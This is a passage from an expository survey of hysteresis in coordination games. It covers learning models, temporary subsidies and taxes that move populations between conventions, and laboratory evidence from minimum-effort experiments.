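Another way to make history matter again is to let people learn about the payoffs while they respond to past behaviour. In *Inertial Coordination Games*, Koh, Li and Uzui (2025) study a population in which the reward for a risky action depends on a fixed but unknown quantity and on how many people took that action in the previous period. Each person receives private information over time. They do not observe past behaviour directly, so they infer it from what others probably believed.

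In the main theorem, the outcome depends on how fast the precision of people's estimates grows, where precision is one divided by the variance of their remaining error. If precision grows more slowly than the square of time, everyone eventually takes the risk-dominant action, whatever the population did at first. If it grows faster, initial behaviour can decide the outcome for a range of payoffs.

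The square comes from how people's cutoff changes. In each period, someone at the cutoff asks how many others were above the previous cutoff. The more uncertain people are, the further the cutoff can move towards risk dominance, so each move is roughly proportional to the typical error. If precision grows as t^p, the error shrinks as t^(−p/2). The sum of these errors over all periods is infinite when p is below 2, so the cutoff can reach risk dominance, but finite when p is above 2, so the cutoff stops short.

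In the two-convention game, suppose b is constant, 2% of people use New at the start, and people's first estimates of b have a standard error of 0.2. Someone choosing in the first period needs to believe that b is above a cutoff of 0.96 to choose New. If everyone then receives one equally accurate new signal per period, precision grows in proportion to time, and the cutoff falls below 0.1 after about 20 periods and continues towards zero. If people instead meet a random partner each period and pool everything they know, precision doubles each period. The cutoff then stops at about 0.34, and for any b between 0 and 0.34 the population stays with Old permanently, even though its members end up knowing b almost exactly.

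Good information therefore does not necessarily help a population escape Old. People who quickly learn the true payoffs also become confident that others are still using Old. Players in this model need not look ahead, because they can change their action freely in every period. In the model of Burdzy and colleagues, people also know the payoffs exactly, but they must commit to an action, so they care about what later players will choose. Whether accurate knowledge preserves or undermines Old depends on whether people respond mainly to others' past or future actions.

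Koh and colleagues show that risk dominance can fail among people who process all their information correctly. They keep the underlying payoff fixed, so their theorem does not directly determine when a population would switch as b drifts.

### Survival as evidence

People may also learn from a convention's survival. In *Learning and Hysteresis in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2011) considers people who repeatedly decide whether to invest. A boom continues as long as enough of them invest. During a boom the stock of goods tends to grow, and investing becomes more expensive. Each person knows their own cost but not the average.

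Both investing and not investing are self-fulfilling from a certain stock up to a higher one, where the boom has to end. If people have no memory and start with a flat prior over the average cost, the global-games argument gives a single switching point within this range. When a boom requires half the population to invest, the switching point is in the middle of the range.

But if people remember that the boom survived a rise in costs, they can infer that the average cost is lower than they had feared, so they become more willing to invest at the next stage. Each further stage that the boom survives strengthens this belief. When people learn in many small steps, the boom lasts until the far end of the range, the latest point at which anyone could justify it. Rungcharoenkitkul calls this maximum hysteresis.

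Something similar could happen as b rises slowly. Each time a small improvement in New failed to attract many users, people would have reason to think that others find switching harder than expected, and so to stay with Old after the next improvement. The effect depends on gradual change, because if costs rise in large steps, the boom can collapse before people have learned enough to sustain it. It also depends on people observing only whether the boom continues, because they would learn much more about costs from detailed figures on how many were investing.

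### A few farsighted people among many who follow

Real populations probably contain some people who plan ahead and many who do not. Masiliūnas (2019), in *Overcoming Inefficient Lock-in in Coordination Games with Sophisticated and Myopic Players*, asks when farsighted players can lead myopic ones out of a bad equilibrium. The myopic players use past behaviour, with more weight on recent behaviour, to estimate how likely others are to choose the better action, and then maximise their immediate payoff. The farsighted players know this and can adopt the better action early, at a loss, to change what the others expect.

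Suppose 11 players each choose between a safe action that always pays 1 and a better action that pays 4 if at least five others choose it and nothing otherwise. A myopic player switches to the better action once they think each of the others will choose it with probability above 35%. If four farsighted players start choosing it, the myopic players see 40% of the others doing so, and their estimate slowly rises towards 40%. If each observation loses a tenth of its weight per period, the myopic players switch after about 16 periods when everyone had previously chosen the safe action for ten periods, and after about 8 when everyone had done so for only two.

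With the longer history, the four teachers each give up 1 per period for 16 periods and then gain 3 per period. This is worthwhile if they plan at least 22 periods ahead. Masiliūnas shows more generally that longer planning horizons and shorter bad histories make an escape more likely and faster. In this model, any movement is towards the better equilibrium, because farsighted players have no reason to teach others to leave it.

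But teaching is itself a coordination problem. If one of the four farsighted players doesn't teach, the myopic players see at most 30% using the better action and never switch. Each farsighted player therefore wants to teach only if the other three do, so it is also an equilibrium for none of them to teach.

The method is also hard to extend to a large population. In the two-convention game at b = 0.5, the teachers would have to make up more than a quarter of the population to convince everyone else. When that means millions of people, no single teacher makes a noticeable difference, and each would do better to keep using Old until the other teachers had succeeded.

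## Temporary changes that move a population to the other equilibrium

In a large population, nobody gains by being the first to switch to New, but an outside authority can temporarily make New worth choosing. The authority changes a parameter until the equilibrium near Old disappears, waits for people to switch, and then restores the parameter. If an equilibrium near New exists at the original value, hysteresis keeps the population there.

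A government that pays each user of New a subsidy s raises New's advantage from b to b + s. At β = 4 and b = 0.1, about 3.5% of the population uses New before the subsidy. Any subsidy above 0.166 raises the advantage past the fold at 0.266. Nearly everyone then switches, and almost 99% still use New after the subsidy ends.

A smaller subsidy has no lasting effect, because the few people it attracts switch back. *Changing the Game* (2026) makes the same point about two players who always choose best replies. A subsidy to the new action removes the old equilibrium only if a player would prefer the new action even when their partner still uses the old one. In the two-convention game without noise, this requires b + s > 1. The alternative is to abolish the old action, for example by a ban, but this works reliably only if the remaining choices have one clearly good equilibrium.

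### How large a subsidy, and for how long

The subsidy can end once enough people use New for its share to keep growing unaided. At b = 0.1 and β = 4 this takes about 40% of the population. If each person reconsiders once a year on average, the minimum duration and cost are:

| Yearly subsidy per user of New | Years until 40% use New | Total cost per member of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | never | no limit |
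| 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Costs are in units of a year's payoff in an all-Old population. A subsidy that is barely large enough is the most expensive, because the population moves slowly past the point where the old equilibrium used to be, and the government pays early users for years. In practice the subsidy should last a little longer than the table indicates, since a population exactly at the border could end up at either equilibrium.

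Moving to New raises the average payoff from 0.94 to 1.07 a year, so the gain covers the cost of the larger subsidies in about a year. During the switch, while people are divided between the conventions, the average payoff excluding the subsidy briefly falls to about 0.55.

Close to the fold, a rule relates the size of a push to its duration. Let R be the maximum amount by which b + s exceeds the fold, and let t_e be the time b + s spends above the fold. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) shows that a system is on the borderline between jumping and returning when t_e²·R equals a constant.

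The constant follows from the equation near the fold, dy/dt = δ + a·y². If the push rises and falls as a parabola, δ = R(1 − 4t²/t_e²), then y = Rt is a solution when t_e²·R = 4/a. This solution begins at the stable equilibrium and ends at the unstable one, so it is the borderline case. At β = 4 the constant 4/a is about 2.8, so a push that peaks 0.01 above the fold must stay above it for about 17 years to cause the jump, and one that peaks 0.04 above it must stay for about 8. The 2017 paper applies the law to a model of the Indian monsoon, where the aim is to avoid the jump.

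A subsidy can also be too large. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) considers a planner who must commit to a subsidy before knowing the payoffs, while the players observe them with small errors. A subsidy above the best level makes the players coordinate on an inefficient outcome, so the planner should subsidize conservatively. In the two-convention game, such players choose New when b + s is positive, but New is better for everyone when b is above −e, so the best subsidy is e. With e = 0.5 and a subsidy of 0.8, they would choose New even at b = −0.7, where each player gets 0.8 from New before the subsidy but would get 1 from Old.

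Hysteresis can make the effect of such a mistake permanent. Suppose e = 0, b = −0.1 and β = 4, and a government that overestimates the value of New pays a subsidy of 0.4 for a few years. The population moves to New and stays there after the payments stop, and each member earns 0.84 instead of 0.97.

### A tax on both conventions

An authority can also remove the equilibrium near Old without favouring New, by making choices less precise. Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the payoff difference. A tax that takes a share τ of everyone's payoff multiplies the difference by 1 − τ, so it has the same effect as reducing β to β(1 − τ). With less at stake, people choose the less profitable convention more often.

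At b = 0.1 and β = 4, the equilibrium near Old disappears once the tax exceeds 31%. The share using New then jumps from 24% to 93%, and it rises to almost 99% when the government removes the tax. A tax of 40% must last about 10 years to bring 40% of the population to New, and a tax of 60% about 3.7 years. The government can return the revenue in equal payments to everyone, which leaves the difference in payoff between the conventions unchanged. The lasting loss is then the poorer coordination during those years.

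The method works only if there is already some noise in people's choices and the tax does not reduce it. For example, if people differ in their tastes, a tax on money earnings gives those tastes more weight. But if everyone always picks the better-paying convention, a tax below 100% does not change how the conventions rank, so it does not change anyone's choice.

Leonardos and colleagues use this idea to design a mechanism for replacing a wasteful technology. They doubt that governments can rely on preferential subsidies, because these are expensive to maintain, encourage gaming, and often fail to offset what users lose by leaving a large network. In their mechanism, the authority controls a temperature T = 1/β and treats both technologies alike.

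Users of the old technology bear an extra cost γ, which corresponds to b. For each γ there is a critical temperature above which the old equilibrium no longer exists. The equilibrium disappears at the fold, as before, but here the noise rises while b stays fixed. The critical temperature is lower when γ is larger, so a smaller temporary rise in temperature is enough to move the population out of the old equilibrium. At γ = 0.185, for example, the critical temperature is about 0.3.

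The mechanism starts with the population at the old technology and T = 0. The authority raises T, and use of the old technology declines gradually until T reaches the critical value. Just above that value, the population moves to the only remaining equilibrium. The authority then lowers T to zero, and everyone ends up using the new technology. In the example that Leonardos and colleagues plot, the old technology's share falls from 69% to 15% at the jump. The fold formula gives γ of about 0.04 and T of about 0.43 for these shares.

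The authority can raise T in one step or in many, as long as it waits for the population to settle. The jump begins when only 31% use the new technology, but at γ = 0.04 and T = 0 the technology needs 48% adoption to spread by itself. If the authority removed its influence as soon as the jump began, the population would return to the old technology. Leonardos and colleagues describe a minority of adopters as enough to make the change permanent, but this holds only while T stays high.

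### How robust the mechanism is

Two theorems address how the mechanism performs when the model contains errors. The first adds an unknown disturbance to the incentive to switch. The disturbance may depend on the current share in any way, even adversarially, but its size must stay below some ε₀ that is smaller than both γ and 1 − γ. The mechanism still works if the authority raises T above the critical temperature for γ − ε₀. With γ = 0.185 and ε₀ = 0.1, that temperature is about 0.38 instead of 0.30. The limit on ε₀ rules out disturbances that would make the old technology risk-dominant.

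The second theorem allows for stronger or weaker network effects. Each user's benefit is the technology's share raised to the power α − 1, so α = 2 is the linear case. Leonardos and colleagues state that a temperature of 0.5 is enough for every α above 1, but their proof leaves out the values between 2 and 3, where this bound is slightly too low. At α = 2.5, an old technology with an extra cost below about 0.009 survives at T = 0.5, and removing it takes a temperature of about 0.53. A moderate temperature is still always enough. For α above about 2.5, stronger network effects make the old technology easier to remove, because everyone benefits less when the population is divided.

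Their application is cryptocurrency mining. Under proof of work, miners secure the network by performing computations that use a great deal of electricity. Under proof of stake, they commit units of the currency instead. A larger network is safer and therefore worth more, so a miner has reason to stay with the others. They propose taxing all exchanges between cryptocurrencies and ordinary money for a limited time.

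Such a tax would probably fall on revenue, with no deduction for electricity. Electricity would then take up a larger share of miners' after-tax revenue, which would strengthen the tax's effect. In the two-convention game at b = 0.1 and β = 4, this would lower the required tax from 31% to 26%. Leonardos and colleagues similarly expect a temporary rise in electricity prices to speed up the change.

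### Exploration can select the worse convention

A uniform tax spares the government from having to decide which convention to support, but the population may then move to the wrong one. Suppose b = −0.2, e = 0.5 and β = 4. Everyone is better off near New, although Old is risk-dominant. Temporary policies then have these results:

| Starting convention | Temporary policy | Final convention | Average payoff before | Average payoff after |
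|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | subsidy of 0.5 to users of New | New | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Old | 50% tax on everyone | Old | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New | 50% tax on everyone | Old | 1.16 | 0.99 |

During the tax, 13% of the population uses New, whichever convention it started from. When the tax ends, that share falls below 1%. A tax of only 14% would be enough to eliminate the equilibrium near New.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, by two of the same researchers, proves this for pairs of learners who use the smooth form of Q-learning. The proof assumes that the same action is each player's better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. If either player explores enough and both later stop exploring, the pair ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium, regardless of where they started or how much the other player explored.

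This happens because there is a gap between the two branches of logit equilibria. At b = −0.2, the gap runs from 50% to 60% of the population using New. Once noise has pushed the share using New below 50%, the population cannot cross this gap back to New as the noise falls, so it settles at Old.

The resulting gain or loss has no upper limit. In one family of games from the proof, two players who choose the first action earn 2M each, and two who choose the second earn 2 each. If they choose different actions, the one who chose the first earns 0 and the other earns 2M − 1. For M = 2, this is van Damme's stag hunt. The second action is always risk-dominant, so exploration moves a pair from earning 2M each to earning 2 each, and M can be arbitrarily large.

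Raising the payoff of 0 to 1.5 makes the first action risk-dominant. Exploration then moves a pair that was earning 2 to an outcome worth 2M. In terms of the two conventions, b is −1/3 in the first family and 1/3 in the second, while e grows with M. The gain or loss is unlimited because it can depend almost entirely on a benefit that nobody responds to.

With more actions, the amount of exploration also affects the outcome. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* simulates a game in which each player has ten actions and both players' incentives follow a potential with a maximum of 10. With strong exploration, runs from a hundred starting points all ended at the maximum. When one player explored less, every run ended at 9.561, even those that started near the maximum. In both cases, exploration removed the effect of the starting point.

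### Players who prefer different equilibria

When the players favour different equilibria, the order and timing of the changes can decide the outcome. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, work through a game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same action. If both choose the first action, the first player earns 10 and the second player earns 2. If both choose the second action, the first player earns 5 and the second player earns 4. Each player has a separate temperature.

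At first, the temperatures are about 1 for the first player and 2 for the second. The players are near the second equilibrium, choosing the first action with probabilities x = 0.05 and y = 0.14. The authority raises the first player's temperature to 5, which leaves only one equilibrium, with x about 0.57 and y about 0.43. When the authority lowers the temperature back to 1, x rises to 0.997 and y to about 0.73. Both temperatures are then back to their starting values, but play is near the other equilibrium.

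Yang and colleagues also describe this as taxation. If a temperature of 1 means no tax, the second player pays a 50% tax throughout, while the first player's rate rises from zero to 80% and then returns to zero. They call such mechanisms cheap because the authority has to act only for a limited time.

However, the second player's expected payoff before tax falls from about 3.3 to 1.5, while the first player's rises from about 4.2 to 7.3. The sum rises from 7.4 to 8.7, so the first player could compensate the second, but the mechanism includes no such payment.

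The second player's temperature determines which equilibrium the authority can reach. In this game, raising and then lowering the first player's temperature leads to the first equilibrium if the second player's temperature is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, and to the second equilibrium if it is below. To reach the first equilibrium, the authority must also lower the first player's temperature before the second's. If it lowered the second player's temperature to 1 while the first player's was still 5, play would move back towards the second equilibrium.

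Yang and colleagues prove that a sequence of this kind can reach the better equilibrium in any two-player, two-action coordination game, unless both players would lose more by deviating alone from the worse equilibrium than from the better one. This exception applies to the two-convention game when b is between −e and 0.

Keeping a player's choices partly random can sometimes give a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. In one example, the two equilibria each have a total payoff of about 1, and permanent randomness by one player raises it to about 1.5. The authority must maintain its control, because the players would return to an ordinary equilibrium without it.

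### Whether players would agree to the path

In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2018) look for tax paths that the players themselves might accept. They tax two players at separate rates and change the rates slowly enough for play to follow the logit equilibrium. A higher tax makes a player's choices less precise, and in some games the other player responds in a way that leaves the taxed player better off. Some paths therefore raise both players' payoffs at every small step, and both players are still better off when the tax rates return to their original levels. These are payoffs before tax, so the players would be sure to gain at each step only if they got the revenue back.

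Wolpert and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the next small step:

- Under "anarchy", each player changes their own rate in whichever direction raises their own expected payoff.
- Under "socialism", a regulator picks the change in both rates that most increases the sum of payoffs.
- Under a "market", the players bargain and agree on the change that maximizes the product of their gains.

They started all three procedures from several points in one game and added up the payoffs along each path, giving less weight to later ones. Anarchy always did worst. The market did better than socialism when later payoffs counted for much less than early ones, and socialism did better otherwise. These results come from a single two-player game, so they are weak evidence about the economic systems the procedures are named after.

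None of the three procedures would move a population from Old to New in the two-convention game. At b = 0.1 and β = 4, each small increase in a uniform tax lowers the average payoff, from 0.94 without a tax to 0.66 just before the jump. A regulator or a group of bargainers who looked only one step ahead would therefore never start raising the tax. Someone who chose their own tax rate wouldn't raise it either, since a higher rate would make their own choices worse and have no noticeable effect on anyone else's. These procedures are local searches over tax rates, and they stop for the same reason as a local search over conventions.

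A planner who knows all the equilibria can choose a path on which things get worse before they improve. Wolpert and colleagues give an example in which one player gains throughout while the other loses at first and gains later. They suggest compensating the second player with money from a bond, which both players repay at the end.

Such agreements may not last. If the players bargain over the whole path at the start and bargain again halfway, they will generally change the rest of the path. Someone who has already received compensation might then refuse to go on, so the plan may need a binding commitment.

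### When the budget depends on the outcome

In practice, an authority's budget may depend on the behaviour it is trying to change, whereas the cases so far assume it has whatever money it needs. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026) studies a population whose members either pay their taxes or evade them, and tend to copy those who do better. The government spends a fixed share of its revenue on catching evaders, so widespread evasion weakens enforcement.

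Surprisingly, this feedback does not create hysteresis by itself. Let c be the share of people who pay, D the rate at which the police would catch an evader if everyone else paid, and F the fine, in years of tax. Evasion spreads by imitation at a rate λ, and evaders give up of their own accord at a rate μ. The number of evaders then grows, per evader, at the rate

λc(1 − FDc) − Dc − μ

Without fines, this is a straight line in c. It crosses zero at most once, so the population has one stable outcome. Fines add a term in c², because lower compliance reduces the police budget and therefore the fine an evader can expect. The curve can then cross zero twice, so both widespread payment and widespread evasion can be stable. Education that makes evasion feel worse can have the same effect if tax revenue pays for it. Fixing the budget at an absolute amount makes the curve straight again and removes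 the hysteresis. Meacci and colleagues note that these results depend on having only two groups and may fail when, for example, rich people pay more tax than poor people.

With a fine of 30 years' tax, the government must spend about 2.3% of public funds on enforcement to keep a compliant population compliant. To restore compliance after a collapse, it must spend more than 3.6%. The larger budget can be temporary, since 2.3% is enough again once people pay. With the model's rates of λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 a year, the detection rate needed to restore compliance is at most 2.78 times the rate needed to maintain it, whatever the fine.

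Heavier fines reduce both budgets but widen the gap between them. The government can avoid hysteresis by keeping the fine at 1.25 years' tax, but it must then spend 8.7% on enforcement permanently.

The main drawback of a rescue is how long it takes. When the budget is just above the threshold, the duration is inversely proportional to the square root of the extra budget, in line with the inverse-square law. Halving the number of evaders takes about 490 years with a budget 1% above the threshold and about 120 years with one 10% above it. When a few people also start evading spontaneously, even a budget 50% above the threshold takes almost 90 years to bring evasion below 5%.

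Meacci and colleagues took these rates from an earlier theoretical model, not from data, so the comparisons are more informative than the specific numbers of years. They also considered only budgets that stay constant during the rescue. Still, like the subsidy table, their results suggest pushing well past the threshold for a limited time instead of staying just above it.

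## Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, an experimenter can pay people to play a coordination game, change the payoffs a little at a time, and bring different groups to the same payoffs by different routes. If the groups then behave differently, their history matters. Most experiments of this kind use the minimum-effort game, in which the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. They show that history matters a great deal, though often not in the way the S-curve predicts.

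### Large groups fall to the lowest effort

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the standard version of the experiment in 1990. In their design, which Crawford describes, 14 to 16 people each choose an effort from 1 to 7, learn the group's lowest effort, and play again, usually for ten rounds. Each player receives 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort, and pays 10 cents for each unit of their own. They earn $1.30 each if all choose 7 and $0.70 each if all choose 1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a player who alone goes higher pays for extra effort without raising the minimum, and a player who goes lower saves 10 cents per unit but loses 20.

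In all seven of their large groups, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and 12 of 14 settled on 7. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines these results with those of later studies. After five rounds, the groups had reached these outcomes:

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
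|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1. In a pair, 7 is the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to choose it. In a group of 15, 7 is better only if each of the 14 others is more than 95% likely to choose it.

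Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran nine-player games in which the reward depended on the median effort, so no single player could drag it down. According to Crawford, these groups always converged to the equilibrium that matched their first-round median, which varied from group to group and was usually inefficient. In the large minimum-effort groups, where one player could lower everyone's reward, effort fell to the lowest level wherever it started.

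### Moving the cost up and down

Romero tested whether groups show the hysteresis that the theorem for this game predicts. In the experiment, 128 students played in 32 groups of four, which stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, each student chose an effort of 1.5 or 6, with payoffs in dollars.

In sixteen groups, the cost per unit of effort, c, started at −0.05, where high effort earns more than low effort regardless of what the others do. It rose in small steps to 1.05, where low effort earns more regardless of what the others do, and then fell back. In the other sixteen groups, the cost started high, fell, and then rose again. Each group therefore played at a cost of 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time. At that cost, players earn $3 each if all choose high effort and $0.75 each if all choose low effort. A player who chooses high effort loses $1.50 if any other player chooses low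 effort.

| Path of the cost | Rounds at c = 0.5 | Individual choices of high effort | Rounds in which the whole group chose high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low start, rising | 16–18 | 88% | 85% |
| Low start, falling after the peak | 45–47 | 71% | 56% |
| High start, falling | 19–21 | 35% | 13% |
| High start, rising after the trough | 45–47 | 72% | 69% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 48 observations, three rounds for each of sixteen groups. On their first visit to a cost of 0.5, groups whose cost had risen from a low start reached joint high effort in 41 of 48 observations, compared with 6 of 48 for groups whose cost had fallen from a high start. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The temporary fall in cost then raised the count in the latter groups from 6 to 33, even though the payoffs were the same before and after it.

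These numbers come from the 2011 working paper. Its conclusion gives the last figure as 72% of groups, but its table shows that 72% is the share of individual choices. The abstract of Romero's 2015 article gives no percentages but reports the same main result, that effort at a cost of 0.5 is significantly higher after a rise in cost than after a fall.

The averages also do not show how sharply the groups divided between those that had settled on high effort and those that had not. All four members of a group chose high effort in 69% of rounds. If 72% of players had chosen it independently of each other, this would have happened in only 27% of rounds.

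### Where the S-curve fits badly

For this experiment, the logit rule predicts that, at any level of noise, a group that has faced a cost above 1 will stay mostly at low effort until the cost falls below 1/8. When the cost exceeds 1, low effort always pays more, so every player should choose high effort less than half the time. The chance that all three of a player's partners choose high effort is then below 1/8. While the cost remains above 1/8, low effort therefore still pays more on average, and each player should continue to choose high effort less than half the time.

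By contrast, the low-start groups still reached joint high effort more than half the time when the cost returned to 0.5 after its peak.

Rounds 45 to 47 are especially informative because all 32 groups then faced the same cost with the same amount of practice. Half had come down from a cost above 1 and half had come up from a cost below 0, so they should have been on opposite branches. Yet joint high effort occurred in 27 of 48 cases among the groups that had come down and 33 of 48 among those that had come up. The gap between them had shrunk from 35 cases on the first visit to this cost to 6.

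Learning makes this harder to explain. Crawford's analysis of the earlier experiments suggests that random variation in people's choices falls steadily towards zero as they learn to predict each other. In the logit model, less noise moves the two branches further apart, so the gap should have grown as people learned.

The low-start groups also kept choosing high effort at costs where it made little sense. In a round with a cost of 0.99, 42 of their 64 members chose it. Low effort guaranteed them about 2 cents, while high effort would bring 6 cents if all four group members chose it but lose $4.44 if anyone did not. The logit model needs a precision of about 200 per dollar to have a high-effort equilibrium at this cost, over a hundred times what it needs at a cost of 0.5. Players that precise would almost never choose low effort on the high branch at 0.5, but the same players had done so 12%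 of the time as the cost rose.

A group's history may explain this better than its current payoffs do. Players saw only whether the whole group had chosen high effort, so one person's lapse ended the group's run of successes. Someone who expected the cost to fall again had a reason to keep the run going through a few nearly worthless rounds.

### Temporary bonuses

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that were already stuck at low effort. Four participants played employees of a firm, and each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each received 200 points plus B points for each unit of the group's lowest effort, and paid 5 points for each unit of their own effort. B was 6 for the first ten rounds, which made high effort barely worthwhile, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of 58 groups.

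For the next ten rounds, some groups had a bonus of 8, 10 or 14, and a control group stayed at 6. Dividing 5 by the bonus gives the equivalent of Romero's cost c.

| Bonus in rounds 11–20 | Equivalent cost c | Average effort predicted by the fitted logit model | Average effort, rounds 11–15 | Average effort, rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 12.6 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
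| 10 | 0.50 | 13.0 | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 25.7 |

Every increase in the bonus raised effort, but the largest increase raised it no more than the smallest. Brandts and Cooper suspect that people with the largest bonus were already earning enough to stop looking for more, though they call this pure speculation. The announcement of a new block of rounds cannot explain the rise, because the control group had the same pause and its lowest effort did not change.

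According to the theory of temporary pushes, a bonus has a lasting effect only if it removes the bad equilibrium. If employees could choose only 0 or 40, the argument for Romero's groups would apply, and low effort would survive until c fell below 1/8, but even the largest bonus lowered c only to 0.36. For the actual game, which had five effort levels, Brandts and Cooper fitted the logit model to the first ten rounds, and the fitted model predicted almost no response.

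They also report that their game has only one logit equilibrium, which would rule out hysteresis in the model. The equilibrium can be unique only if choices are noisy enough, because the game has five strict Nash equilibria, and each has a logit equilibrium close to it once choices are sufficiently precise.

In every stuck group that received a larger bonus, at least one person immediately raised their effort by two levels or more. The group's lowest effort in round 20 averaged 16 where only one person did so and 30 where all four did. People who did not respond at first often followed a round later, and those who had chosen 0 in round 11 chose 14 on average in round 12. In a learning model that Brandts and Cooper fitted to the earlier rounds, that average was below 3 and the recovery collapsed, even though some of the simulated players looked ahead.

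The bonus therefore seems to have worked mainly as a signal to raise effort together. After each round, players could see the effort of all four group members, so they could tell who was leading. Brandts and Cooper report that in a related experiment, groups that saw only the lowest effort escaped low effort much less often.

Ten groups went from a bonus of 14 back to 6 for the last ten rounds. In eight of them, the lowest effort was above zero at that point. Two of the eight stayed at 40 throughout. In the other six, at least one person cut their effort at once. Two of these six groups recovered because the other members held steady, while in the remaining four the cut spread and the group settled at a lower level. On average, effort stayed well above where it had been before the bonus was raised. Brandts and Cooper drew the same conclusions about the size of the bonus and its removal in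 the version they published in 2006.

A bonus of 14 was slightly less effective when groups had been left stuck for twenty rounds instead of ten, but the difference was statistically significant only under the less cautious of two methods. This is some evidence that habit is not the main obstacle, since ten more rounds of low effort should have strengthened the habit considerably.

### Growing the group or the stakes

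Because pairs nearly always succeed and large groups nearly always fail, group size can serve as the changing parameter. Weber started with two players and added others, usually one at a time, until there were twelve. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort of every earlier round, while in three others they waited in another room and knew none of these results.

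When the nine informed groups first reached twelve members, the lowest effort was 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. In all five groups that began with twelve players, the lowest effort fell to 1. The result is notable because no large group had previously sustained the highest effort in this game, but the sample is small. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, the difference between the informed groups and those that began large was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.1).

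The three uninformed groups grew on the same schedule as five informed groups. All three were at 1 by the time they had eight members, while two of the informed groups were still at 7 when they reached twelve. The path of group size alone therefore does not determine the outcome. Newcomers who do not know the group's history choose like beginners, and in this game one cautious beginner is enough to lower the payoff of everyone who chose a higher number.

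Growing a group well is also difficult. In a follow-up that Weber describes, four people acting as managers decided when to add players, and all of them added players too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly and built groups of twelve, where the lowest effort was 6 in one group and 7 in the other. Weber points out that this approach doesn't help a group that is already large and stuck at low effort.

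Experimenters have also kept groups fixed and raised the stakes. In one twelve-round experiment, each member could contribute a set amount (the stake) or nothing, and contributions paid off only if everyone contributed. All groups faced the same high stake in the last six rounds. In the final round, 61% of groups coordinated if the stake had risen in small steps, 33% if it had been low and then jumped, and 17% if it had been high from the start.

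The logit model predicts the opposite, that nobody ends up contributing when the stake rises slowly from a very small amount. In the model, raising the stake has the same effect as making choices more precise, so play should follow the path that starts at random choice. When three or more players choose at random, the chance that all the others contribute is at most a quarter. Contributing was worthwhile only if that chance was above a half, so the path leads away from contributing. People evidently do not choose at random when little is at stake. Many contribute, and the group learns at little risk that its members can rely on each other.

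### Norms that few people support

A bad social norm may persist because it is an equilibrium of a coordination game, so that people follow it even though they know that most others dislike it too. It may also persist through pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately dislike the norm but wrongly think that others support it. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *‘Everybody’s doing it’*, compared these explanations by varying what participants knew about each other's preferences. They found clear support for pluralistic ignorance. They also found that bad norms persist more readily when social interactions matter more to people's payoffs.

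The second finding fits the two-convention game, where stronger network effects make Old harder to leave. The first finding does not fit players who respond only to what others are currently doing. Learning about other people's preferences changes neither these players' payoffs nor the current share of users, so it should not help a population leave Old. If it does help, people must be using it to predict what others will do next.

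### Habit, trust, selection and expectations

A difference between groups with different histories is good evidence of hysteresis in a broad sense, but much weaker evidence that people follow a branch of equilibria until it ends, because several other mechanisms produce similar differences.

Habit is the simplest explanation. A person who has pressed the same button for fifteen rounds may press it again without thinking about the payoffs. This can explain why groups stay at high effort as the cost rises. It cannot explain why most members of the low-start groups were choosing high effort after the cost had been above 1, unless they had never stopped choosing it. It also cannot explain why a bonus that barely changed the incentives made whole groups move at once.

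Trust learned from earlier rounds explains more of the results. It fits the low-start groups' recovery, the failure of Weber's uninformed groups and the success of slowly rising stakes. Some of this trust extends to strangers. When all the players in the experiment with varied stakes were later mixed into new groups, those who had experienced a gradual rise were 12 percentage points more likely to contribute at first. The difference shrank when their new partners did not also contribute, so people were updating a belief about others rather than just repeating an action.

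Comparing groups by the histories they created themselves introduces a selection problem. Cautious people tend to choose the safe action both early and later, so an early failure can appear to cause a later one. Al-Ubaydli assigned histories at random and found that they do affect later play, but that naturally occurring histories exaggerate the effect, partly because people differ in their attitudes to risk. Romero's comparison of the first visits to a cost of 0.5 largely avoids this problem because the experimenter set the path of the cost. However, the groups that stayed at high effort through the peak may still have contained unusually bold people.

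Selecting who plays together can also improve coordination. In a later experiment by Van Huyck and his colleagues, which Crawford describes, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in a median game. All eight groups reached the best equilibrium within three to five rounds, whereas none of six groups had reached it without an auction. Crawford argues that the auction both selected optimistic players and helped them predict each other's choices, because anyone who paid a high price could recover it only at the best equilibrium. Riedl and co-authors let players choose whom to interact with in a minimum-effort game, and groups of all sizes reached the highest effort. People who worked hard excluded those who did not, and the excluded players then learned to work hard.

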